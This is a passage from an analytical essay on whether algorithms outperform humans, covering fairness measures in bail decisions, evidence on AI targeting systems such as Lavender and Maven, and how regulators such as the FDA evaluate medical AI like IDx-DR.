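A more modest goal than ranking humans and algorithms is to show that a court could replace its current rule with one that is both fairer and more accurate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a preliminary paper dated October 2026, works out when this is possible even though some outcomes are missing. Every rule has an error rate for each of two groups and a fairness gap between the groups. A rule is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other rule based on the same recorded facts does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one.

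In a hypothetical example, a court's rule is to detain everyone with a certain kind of record, but judges don't always follow it. Of 100 such people, judges released 70, and 10 of those offended while 60 did not. Nobody knows what the other 30 would have done if released. The assumption most favorable to the rule is that all 30 would have offended. Detaining all 100 would then be a mistake in 60 cases, and releasing them all would be a mistake in 40. Releasing everyone therefore produces at least 20 fewer errors than detaining everyone, whatever the other 30 would have done.

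The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, it is enough to check this assumption, the one most favorable to the current rule. If the current rule is off the frontier even then, the same alternative rule makes fewer errors in both groups, with no larger gap in fairness, whatever the missing outcomes are. This conclusion is unusually strong because it requires no guesses about how detained people would have behaved.

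This method can't show that an algorithm is better than a judge, however. It requires the current rule to use only recorded facts, as a points score does, but judges also respond to things nobody records, such as what a defendant says at the hearing. Researchers could compare the alternative with a formula that imitates the judge, but the judge may do better than the formula, as the stronger judges in Angelova's study did.

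The proof also measures fairness by selection rates, which researchers can calculate without knowing outcomes. Chouldechova thought this measure suited hiring or university admissions, but found it hard to justify for predicting reoffending, where groups may differ in risk. For other measures, the paper must rely on the same assumption as imputation. The paper has not yet applied either method to real data.

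### Are these measures requirements of fairness?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness. In his thought experiment, people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 per cent. It uses the only relevant fact about each person and ignores which room they are in, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

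Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people in the first room have coins with a 90 per cent chance of heads and ten have coins with a 10 per cent chance. In the second room, the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. If the coins land as expected, half the coins in each room come up heads. The algorithm's false positive and false negative rates are both 10 per cent in the first room and 40 per cent in the second. Of the coins it predicts will land heads, 90 per cent do in the first room and 60 per cent in the second. With other mixes of coins, rates of selection would differ too. Calibration is the only one of the measures that always holds, so Hedden concluded that it alone could be a requirement of fairness.

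In *People are not coins* (2022), Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied that a coin's label describes that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score describes how other people with similar records behaved. So a defendant, unlike the holder of a coin, can complain that the score ignores what sets them apart from those people. This is a good reason not to assume that real algorithms are as fair as Hedden's. But it doesn't show that equal error rates would answer the defendant's complaint, since an algorithm with equal error rates could still ignore those differences.

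Calibration isn't enough for fairness either. Lenders who practised redlining ignored signs that individual applicants were creditworthy so they could refuse loans to racial minorities. If a lender gave everyone in a neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average risk, the scores would be calibrated as long as that average was accurate.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended the use of error rates to judge fairness. She argued that calibration and predictive parity concern what a court should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns how the court should treat them. She therefore looked at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a decision-maker weighs the harms of the two errors. In the Broward County data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, and about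 0.8 among white defendants. Hellman regarded a difference like this between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof of it.

However, a court can weigh the harms identically for everyone and still produce different ratios of false positives to false negatives. If it flags anyone whose risk is above 50 per cent, it applies a loss ratio of 1 to both groups. But a group with more people just above the threshold will have more false positives, for the same reason that Gaebler and Goel's two groups of borrowers repaid at different rates. Hellman's measure can also disagree with ProPublica's. In the worked example with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, each group has equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, so Hellman's ratio is the same for both, even though one group's false positive rate is four times the other's.

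On either view, it is hard to show that an algorithm is fairer than a human. If Hedden is right, a smaller gap in error rates doesn't make an algorithm fairer, and researchers can't check calibration, the measure that might matter, for judges who don't state probabilities. If Hellman is right, researchers can at least estimate the relevant numbers for both the algorithm and the judges, but a better ratio is only evidence of fairness, and they would still have to rule out innocent explanations.

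### When the choice of measure doesn't matter

This dispute doesn't always need to be settled. Suppose a judge made the flags in the worked example, and an algorithm raises PPV and TPR from 60 to 90 per cent in both groups. The false positive rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent in the first group and from 10 to 2.5 per cent in the second, which shrinks the gap from 30 percentage points to 7.5. False negative rates fall from 40 to 10 per cent in both groups, and selection rates don't change. The algorithm is at least as fair as the judge on every measure and makes fewer errors of both kinds in both groups. The ratio of the false positive rates is still four to one, so someone who judges fairness by that ratio could say it hasn't improved.

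The New York comparison is different because the algorithm's gap was larger for one kind of defendant and no larger for the other. Calling either the algorithm or the humans fairer requires a judgement about which gap matters more.

Even when the gap between groups shrinks on every measure, people can be worse off, because a court can close a gap by treating the favoured group worse. Arnold and colleagues calculated that New York's judges could have eliminated their discrimination by releasing about 2,609 more Black defendants a year, or by detaining about 2,609 more white ones. Either would bring the measure to zero, but the second would only put more people in jail. To support the trade-off argument, a study therefore has to report each group's error rates before and after, not just the gap, so that readers can see whether anyone gained.

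### Like cases and repeated errors

Fairness also concerns individuals. As in sentencing, an algorithm that treats identical files identically removes the luck of drawing a particular judge. In New York, the gap between white and Black release rates, after adjusting for differences in risk, varied across judges with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. How much a Black defendant's race mattered therefore depended partly on which judge they were assigned. Consistency is the algorithm's most secure advantage in fairness, because researchers can demonstrate it without choosing between group measures. But if two defendants have identical files and one has just found a job that the file doesn't mention, treating them identically may be a mistake.

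Consistency also means that an algorithm repeats its mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people who would never misbehave are each arrested three times, and that judges and an algorithm would each wrongly detain them 10 per cent of the time. If each hearing is before a different judge and the judges err independently, about 271 people are wrongly detained at least once, but only one is wrongly detained all three times. If the algorithm makes the same mistake about the same people each time, it wrongly detains 100 people all three times and never detains the other 900, although the total is 300 wrongful detentions either way. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision by one algorithm may wrong nobody, but that arbitrariness becomes a serious moral problem when the same algorithm shuts the same people out of opportunities everywhere.

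Real judges don't err independently, so the contrast is smaller than in this example. If 87 per cent of New York's judges discriminated against Black defendants, a Black defendant who drew a different judge each time would usually have met the same bias. With a shared algorithm, researchers have only one set of errors to find, and a court can correct them everywhere at once. But a court that uses the same algorithm for every case loses the variation between judges that allowed Arnold and colleagues to measure discrimination. It would have to preserve some variation deliberately, for example by applying a more lenient threshold to randomly chosen defendants.

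## What is known about the accuracy of machines in war?

If a machine can tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers can, more civilians will die if it is refused on grounds of dignity. Supporters of autonomous weapons have mostly argued that machines will become better at this, and have offered few measurements of how good they are now. The public evidence is largely a few reported percentages, some of them disputed.

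### Why machines might do better

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots would follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. Soldiers are frightened, exhausted and sometimes angry about friends they have lost, and some of them shoot people they should have spared. A robot has no life of its own to protect and nobody to avenge, so he reasoned that it could wait for better evidence before firing.

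In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller drew on decades of psychological research showing that people are overconfident, rely on stereotypes and favour evidence that fits what they already believe, and that danger makes all this worse. He concluded that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have. He compared the weapons with soldiers as they are, a standard that even critics such as Heyns accept. He also argued that the law would require a state to use such a weapon if doing so could spare civilians.

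Heller also thought that critics exaggerate how much a weapon must understand. The principle of distinction forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but a soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever that soldier is thinking, so the weapon has to recognise the uniform. Combatants surrender through a few recognised actions, such as raising their hands or waving a white flag. Civilians who fire at the enemy or carry ammunition to the front line lose their protection because of what they do, whatever their motives. Heller accepted that intentions still matter in some cases, and that enemies fake surrender or dress as civilians. But he argued that these tricks also work on human soldiers, or enemies would have stopped using them. He saw no obvious way to compare how well humans and machines detect them.

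### Do human errors show that machines err less?

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, agree that humans in war are badly flawed, but they call the insistence that machines will morally outperform humans "an article of faith". They object that Heller compares real soldiers with an idealised machine. One of his figures, 94.78 per cent, is a company's result for sorting photographs of consumer goods. Another, nearly 95 per cent, comes from a promotional video for a scanner for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither product was built for a battlefield, where weather, odd camera angles and a shortage of training footage make recognition harder.

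They are right about those two figures, but their evidence doesn't show that machines will fail. The computer vision research they cite dates from 2020 to 2024, and they accept that more data and better hardware may solve some of the problems. Heller was making a forecast, so the faults of early systems can't refute it, but it can't support the trade-off argument for today's machines either.

Schwarz and Renic also argue that it makes no sense to judge humans and machines by the same standard of effectiveness, since a machine can't understand what it means to kill. No test of accuracy could answer this argument, so it belongs with the dignity objection.

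We can use evidence about soldiers' failings to estimate how many errors a machine might remove, but not how many it would add. Suppose soldiers wrongly fire at 10 of every 1,000 civilians they meet, six times from fear or anger and four times because they mistake a tool for a gun. A machine without emotions avoids the first six errors. If it mistakes tools for guns as often as the soldiers do, it makes only four errors and is much better than they are. If it does so 12 times, it adds eight errors and is worse than the soldiers.

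Some of the worst things soldiers do are deliberate acts rather than errors of recognition. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, cite an official inquiry that found credible evidence that 25 Australian personnel were involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners. They also describe a British marine who shot a wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011 and then told his comrades that he had broken the Geneva Convention. A machine built never to fire on prisoners would have prevented that killing. However, a machine also carries out whatever targeting policy its commanders give it, including an unlawful one that some soldiers would refuse to follow.

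Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also ran one of the few controlled experiments on the subject, in 2024. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labels people, vehicles and buildings on a screen. The labels made no significant difference to their choices. The scenes were fairly simple and the participants trusted their own eyes, so the software had little opportunity to help or harm. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about confusing scenes, or about machines that fire by themselves. But it did test the assumption that such software reduces error, for which the researchers had found little evidence.

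### Lavender's 90 per cent

The best-known accuracy figures concern Lavender, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, and Project Maven, an American programme. Both help people choose targets, but a person approves each strike, so neither is an autonomous weapon in the sense used at the Geneva arms talks.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. According to a passage from the investigation reproduced by the political quiz site iSideWith, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent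 of cases. The army then authorised its sweeping use. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man.

The Israeli military denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, that the system is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must verify each target independently. But Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at an Israeli intelligence unit explained a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation makes the denial hard to accept in full, but it doesn't confirm the 90 per cent figure. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't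 fully check the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

Even if the figure is correct, it does not show that Lavender was more accurate than human analysts. It is the share of flagged people who turned out to be affiliated with Hamas, and nobody has reported the same share for analysts working without the system. It also leaves out the fighters the system missed. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since a random sample of 300 would give a margin of error of only about three and a half percentage points.

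The standard used to judge the sample is a bigger problem. The staff who checked it presumably relied on much the same intelligence as the system did. Common Dreams reports that, according to one officer, most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that a suspect had passed to a son, a brother or a stranger. A checker who reads the file on such a phone may confirm that its owner belongs to Hamas without noticing that somebody else is carrying it. Affiliation with Hamas is also only a proxy for being a lawful target. By the IDF's own account, a lawful target is a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or somebody taking a direct part in hostilities. Hamas also ran Gaza's civil government, so a person could be affiliated with it without being either.

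The 90 per cent figure may not have held for long either. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person becomes a target, so the figure applies only to the cut-off in force when staff drew the sample. Human Rights Watch cites a book by the intelligence unit's commander that suggests repeatedly changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score. Such changes may be a useful sign in peacetime, but many civilians will change both in a war that displaces most of the population.

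The tool in the presentation learned from data on people the military already suspected and a much larger group whose status nobody had confirmed. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports a similar gap in a system used in an earlier conflict. That system had plenty of examples of targets but none of potential targets that analysts had considered and rejected, because the military had not kept those records. This is the selective labels problem again, and the missing examples are the ones that would teach a system whom not to target.

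Some of the officers thought the machine was better than people. One told Abraham that he had more trust in "a statistical mechanism", as quoted in the London Review of Books. Ynet reports that an officer said everyone had lost people on 7 October and the machine made things easier. This is Arkin's argument, made by someone who had used such a system, and grief may well have impaired soldiers' judgement. But the officer was giving an impression and had no measured error rate for the machine or for people.

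### Maven compared with soldiers

Project Maven uses AI to find objects such as vehicles and people in drone and satellite images. The best-known comparison with humans comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites these data, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Nordot adds that the task was to identify a tank, and that the bad conditions were snow.

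| System and conditions | Machine (% correct) | Humans (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, first week of combat trials | About 80 | Not reported |
| Maven, first models in new terrain | Under 30, at times under 10 | Not reported |
| Maven, all conditions (published 2024) | About 60 | 84 |
| Maven, snow or poor visibility (published 2024) | 30 or less | Not reported |
| US Air Force experimental system (2021) | About 25 | Not reported |
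| Lavender, share of flagged people affiliated with Hamas | 90 | Not reported |

The first row comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The second comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Project Maven's reported accuracy varies by task and place, from under 10 to about 80 per cent, so no single figure describes it.

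In the only row with a human baseline, the humans did better. If the figures describe tanks, Maven missed about 40 of every 100 and the analysts missed 16. The figures are old, and AI has improved a great deal since, although journalists were still quoting them in 2026. They don't include the analysts' score in snow, so we can't tell whether bad weather reduced Maven's accuracy more than theirs. They also don't show how often Maven or the analysts mistook a bus for a tank, which matters more for civilians.

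The Air Force system also overstated its accuracy. It reported 90 per cent confidence but was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An operator who used those confidence ratings to decide which targets to double-check would have missed most of the mistakes.

Evidence from Ukraine comes mainly from the companies that make the drones. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. To avoid hitting civilians, Aero Center leaves the final decision to a human operator, as do all the other Ukrainian drone companies Livingstone spoke to. Matviyuk wants drones to have more autonomy and thinks it works well against targets in the open, so he had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

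### What happened when armies used these systems

The US military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records from the monitoring group Airwars to compare the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny lists the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
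| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

These figures can't show that Maven made strikes less accurate, because a rise from about 9 harmful strikes in 64 to about 31 in 153 could easily be chance. The rules for strikes also changed. A presidential directive of March 2017 declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and reported strikes then increased dramatically, according to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia*. Shabibi reports that commanders had previously needed near certainty that they would not harm civilians. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the investigation that Airwars published, says that the military classifies which strikes used Maven, so nobody outside it can separate them from the rest.

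The figures also do not confirm the claim by Maven's advocates that it made strikes safer. Palantir, which supplies the current version, told Shabibi that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply includes no measurements.

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The number of strikes matters to the trade-off argument because Maven is meant to find more targets faster. For example, if human analysts approve 10 strikes a day and one in five kills a civilian, two strikes a day kill civilians. If a machine helps them approve 50 and one in ten kills a civilian, that number rises to five, even though each strike is half as likely to kill a civilian. The machine might still save lives overall if the extra strikes shortened the war,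 but that is a claim about strategy that accuracy measurements can't support.

In 2026 the United States used Maven on a much larger scale against Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how they used Maven.

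On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to a targeting mistake that may have resulted from outdated data. The school building had once been part of the naval base next door. The Decoder reports that an analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but nobody saw the note. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* held people responsible because they had maintained the data.

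This case doesn't clearly support either side of the debate. Poor image recognition doesn't seem to have caused the strike, so it isn't evidence that machines recognize images less accurately than people. But a machine that takes its targets from a faulty database repeats the database's errors, and a reviewer with more time might have compared old satellite photographs with new ones or found the school's website. Software could also have compared the photographs automatically. People and machines both had a part in the system that produced the strike, and most military AI now works in such systems.

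### Why ground truth is scarce

To measure errors in war, somebody has to establish who the dead were. In Somalia, The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had counted between 71 and 139 civilians killed since 2007, when the official figure was two. By 2025, the range in Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* was 91 to 167 and the official figure was five. Airwars also lists reports of between 3,192 and 4,877 militants killed. Depending on which numbers we believe, civilians were between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the dead. With records this uncertain, we could not detect an improvement of a fifth, or even a half.

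Part of the disagreement is about the legal status of the people attacked. In 2019, during the American raid on the compound of the Islamic State's leader in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. Maven was correct that there was a vehicle, but whether it was a lawful target depends on who was in it, which is still in dispute.

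Secrecy makes the accuracy of machines in war even harder to verify. States carry out legal reviews of new weapons but seldom publish them, and the armed forces that hold the best data have reasons not to release it. DeCamp (2026) notes in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that the American command for Africa stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. By early December 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year.

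Even complete data would not settle whether an attack was proportionate. The law forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The IDF's statement correctly stresses that commanders judge this on what they know before a strike, not on its results. As with prison sentences, later events cannot show whether the decision was right, so the number of civilians killed does not establish whether a strike was lawful.

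The forecasts behind the judgement can be tested, though. If a commander or a program predicts an average of two civilian deaths per strike over 100 strikes, investigators can count the deaths and compare the actual average with the forecast. A machine could therefore prove better than officers at estimating harm, but people would still have to decide how much harm is too much.

### Few fighters among many civilians

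A high accuracy rate can mislead when fighters are rare. Suppose 100 fighters live among 100,000 civilians, and a machine classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It would label 99 fighters and 1,000 civilians as fighters, so about 91 per cent of the people it labelled as fighters would be civilians.

| | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 100 | 100,000 |
| Flagged as fighters | 99 | 1,000 |
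| Not flagged | 1 | 99,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 people the machine flags are fighters, or 9 per cent. For nine in ten to be fighters, it could flag only 11 civilians, or about one in every 9,000 civilians.

A second check helps only if it adds information. If an analyst reviews everyone flagged, is also right 99 per cent of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the machine's, about 98 fighters and 10 civilians will remain flagged. If the analyst only confirms that each person is male, and half the civilians are, about 500 civilians will remain flagged with the 99 fighters. If the analyst reviews each case properly but from the same misleading file, the result will fall between these two.

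Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy is the share of flagged people who were correctly identified, so it already reflects the base rate. If that figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged were not affiliated with Hamas. That is fewer than two in every 1,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million residents, many of them children whom no such system would be likely to flag. A system could therefore have a very low false positive rate and still mark thousands of people for death by mistake. The 3,700 doesn't include relatives who were at home with the people flagged.

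The base rate also affects which humans a machine can fairly be compared with. Soldiers in a trench assess the few people in front of them, many of whom may be fighters, rather than screening 100,000. If half of those people are fighters, a machine with the same 99 per cent accuracy will be right about 99 per cent of those it flags. Tests in a trench therefore can't show that the machine is safe for searching a city.

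### An enemy who chooses the cases

In war, an enemy deliberately makes real cases differ from test cases, whereas in a hospital they can differ by accident. The enemy can put out decoys, hide weapons, dress fighters as civilians, feed false information to sensors and databases, or alter how an object looks so that software misreads it.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research on how autonomous weapons can fail. In a non-military experiment, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and a recognition program classified the apple as an iPod, a mistake no person would make. Software can also fail in surprising ways when no opponent is trying to fool it. In a demonstration video, a company claimed that its targeting program could tell military vehicles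 from civilian ones, but in the same video the program marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call this problem brittleness. A system's performance can drop sharply when the data it encounters in use differ from its training data, even in ways a person would expect not to matter, and operators may not notice.

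A machine's average accuracy in tests is a poor guide to its accuracy against an enemy who looks for its weaknesses. Suppose a machine is right in 95 per cent of ordinary cases but only 30 per cent of those the enemy has shaped to exploit them, and a human is right in 85 per cent of both. If the enemy shapes a share *s* of cases, the machine's accuracy is 95 − 65*s* per cent. The machine is less accurate than the human once *s* exceeds 10/65, or about 15 per cent.

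But tricks fool people too, as Heller pointed out, so it is unfair to assume that the human's score never falls. The last column of this table assumes that the human is right in only 60 per cent of the shaped cases.

| Cases the enemy shapes (%) | Machine (% correct) | Human who is never fooled (% correct) | Human who is sometimes fooled (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| 10 | 88.5 | 85 | 82.5 |
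| 20 | 82 | 85 | 80 |
| 30 | 75.5 | 85 | 77.5 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 85 | 72.5 |

The machine now stays ahead until the enemy shapes 25 per cent of cases. In general, the break-even share is the machine's lead on ordinary cases divided by the sum of that lead and its deficit on shaped ones, here 10/(10 + 30). If the machine has no deficit on shaped cases, it is better at any share. Heller gives one reason it might have none. A machine with no instinct for self-preservation can watch a supposedly surrendering soldier for longer before firing. This is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

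The share of cases that an enemy sets up to fool the machine will change during a war. An enemy who finds a trick that works will use it more until a software update stops it from working, so whether the machine or humans are more accurate may change repeatedly. A single test before the war would measure only which was more accurate at the start.

### What a fair test would involve

Most of these problems have partial remedies. In a test on a training range with actors, the organisers know who is playing a fighter or a civilian, so they don't have to identify anybody afterwards. Soldiers, machines and soldiers assisted by machines could face the same scenes with the same sensors and time to decide. Most of the people in the scenes should be civilians, including some who carry tools or run towards the soldiers in fear, and some of the fighters should be wounded or surrendering. The organisers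 should report separately how often each group shot civilians, missed fighters and held its fire.

The soldiers and the machine should also each be tested against tricks designed for them. If one team designs all the tricks with only the machine in mind, the soldiers will look better than they are, and if it has only the soldiers in mind, the machine will look better than it is. Separate teams, with equal time and equal knowledge of their targets, could try to fool the soldiers, the machine, and the two working together. They should then try again after the soldiers and the machine have had a chance to adapt.

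By the rule of three, a machine would have to go through 3,000 independently staged encounters with civilians without firing at any of them to show, with 95% confidence, that it wrongly fires at no more than one civilian in 1,000.

Such a test would still favour the soldiers in one important respect, because they would know that nobody was trying to kill them. They would therefore feel little of the fear and anger that Arkin and Heller emphasise. Lack of sleep and time pressure could reproduce some of the strain of combat, though not the grief.

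Only real operations include those conditions. An army could run a machine silently alongside its soldiers, record whom each would have attacked, and have independent investigators establish who those people were. Some of the people whom only the machine would have attacked might never be identified. The comparison would also require more investigators than armed forces now employ for such work. According to Livingstone, the Pentagon cut the workforce of its civilian protection centre by about 90 per cent in February 2026, and reduced the team that assesses civilian casualties in the Middle East from ten people to one.

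## What evidence do regulators require?

A regulator's approval is rarely proof that a machine is better than the people it would replace, because most regulators compare a new system with a fixed target, an older product or nothing at all.

### Four standards

A developer might have to meet any of these standards:

- *A fixed performance target*: the system reaches a figure that the regulator chose beforehand, such as catching 85 per cent of people with a disease.
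- *Equivalence to an earlier product*: the system works about as well as something already on the market.
- *Non-inferiority to humans*: the system is not worse than humans by more than a margin fixed in advance.
- *Superiority to humans*: the system is better than humans by more than chance can explain.

Suppose a trial finds that doctors catch 86 per cent of people with a disease and a machine catches 85 per cent. The difference in sensitivity is −1 percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to +2. If the non-inferiority margin is 5 points, the machine passes because the bottom of the interval, −4, is above −5. To show superiority, the whole interval would have to be above zero. The table compares this trial with three other invented ones.

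| Machine minus doctors (points) | 95% interval | Non-inferior, with a margin of 5? | Superior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 to +2 | Yes | No |
| +3 | +1 to +5 | Yes | Yes |
| +3 | −6 to +12 | No | No |
| −2 | −3 to −1 | Yes | No |

The third machine had the same lead as the second, but its trial was too small to show even that it was not much worse than the doctors. The fourth machine's trial showed that it was worse than the doctors, but it passed because the difference was smaller than the margin. Neither it nor the first machine would have passed with a margin of 2 points, so a reader needs to know the margin to understand what "non-inferior" means.

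Non-inferiority is also much easier to show. Suppose the machine and the doctors each see a separate group of patients and both catch 85 per cent of cases. With 800 diseased patients in each group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of 5 points. If the machine instead catches 86 per cent, a trial needs more than 19,000 diseased patients in each group to have the same chance of showing superiority. A company with a slightly better product therefore has good reason to claim only non-inferiority.

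The trade-off argument requires evidence that the machine performs better than humans, unless the machine would treat people who would otherwise see nobody. That exception is a claim about access to care and needs its own evidence. Meeting a fixed target supports a claim of superiority only if somebody has measured how humans score on comparable cases.

### How medical AI reaches the American market

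The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose or treat disease, with exceptions for some software that supports a clinician's decision. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three routes to market. Most AI devices take the *510(k)* route for moderate-risk products, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (its predicate). A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the *De Novo* route, in which the manufacturer must show, without relying on a predicate, that the device is safe and effective. High-risk devices need *premarket approval*, which requires clinical evidence. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices.

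A device that enters by the De Novo route can become the predicate for later ones, and manufacturers can add those later devices without comparing them with a doctor. A long chain of products can therefore rest on a single study. If each new device's cancer detection rate were 2 percentage points lower than its predicate's, and reviewers considered each gap too small to matter, the sixth device's rate would be 10 points lower than the first's. Real chains may well improve instead, because newer software is usually better.

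For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the FDA has often asked manufacturers for a reader study, in which radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. Such a study can show that radiologists do better with the software's help, but not that the software alone would do better than radiologists.

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time, but AI developers expect to keep changing theirs. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes they plan to make and how they will test them. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission. This partly solves the problem of software updates, but the plan's tests don't have to include a human baseline either.

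### IDx-DR and its missing human arm

In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff in a family doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides, without a doctor reading the photographs, whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist.

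*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested an AI system for diagnosing eye disease on 900 people at ten primary care practices. The staff who took the photographs for the system had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training. To check the system's results, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. By that standard, 198 of the 819 people with complete results had more than mild disease. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

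| Measure | Figure the trial had to rule out (%) | Target (%) | Result (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75 | 85 | 87.2 | 81.8–91.2 |
| Specificity (share of people without the disease whom it cleared) | 77.5 | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.3–92.7 |

Abràmoff and colleagues call the two targets "superiority" endpoints, but IDx-DR was superior only to fixed numbers. Its sensitivity was statistically significantly higher than 75 per cent. The estimate was also above the 85 per cent target, but its confidence interval extends below 85.

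The trial had no human comparison arm. Abràmoff and colleagues instead cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists caught 33, 34 or 73 per cent of cases on the same grading scale. All three figures are below the bottom of IDx-DR's interval, which makes it plausible that the software is more sensitive than an ophthalmologist's ordinary examination. But those ophthalmologists saw different patients, and their results vary too widely to show reliably how others would have done in this trial. Having ophthalmologists examine the same 900 people would have provided a direct comparison.

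The result also depended on the grading against which the software was judged. A nearly identical version had scored 97 per cent in a laboratory study, where the experts graded the same photographs that the software saw. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study of IDx-DR in which sensitivity for the same patients was 91 per cent by one grading system and 68 per cent by another. Only the first figure would have met a target of 85 per cent.

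How a study counts unreadable photographs also affects its accuracy figures. IDx-DR could not grade the photographs of 33 people in the trial, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower its sensitivity to about 83 per cent, although a sensible doctor would refer them. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the software with an ophthalmologist's examination in routine use, and both sensitivity and specificity fell once the researchers included patients without a usable image. The study could not have shown that the software was more accurate than the ophthalmologist, because the researchers treated the ophthalmologist's diagnosis as correct.

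The best argument for IDx-DR is that it could find more cases than ophthalmologists do, even if it is less accurate, because more people would be tested. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. Suppose 100 people have diabetic eye disease and only 50 of them see an ophthalmologist, who never misses a case. The ophthalmologist finds 50 cases. If all 100 were tested at their family doctor's office with software that catches 87 per cent of cases, it would find 87. Some people would then lose their sight if regulators refused the software.

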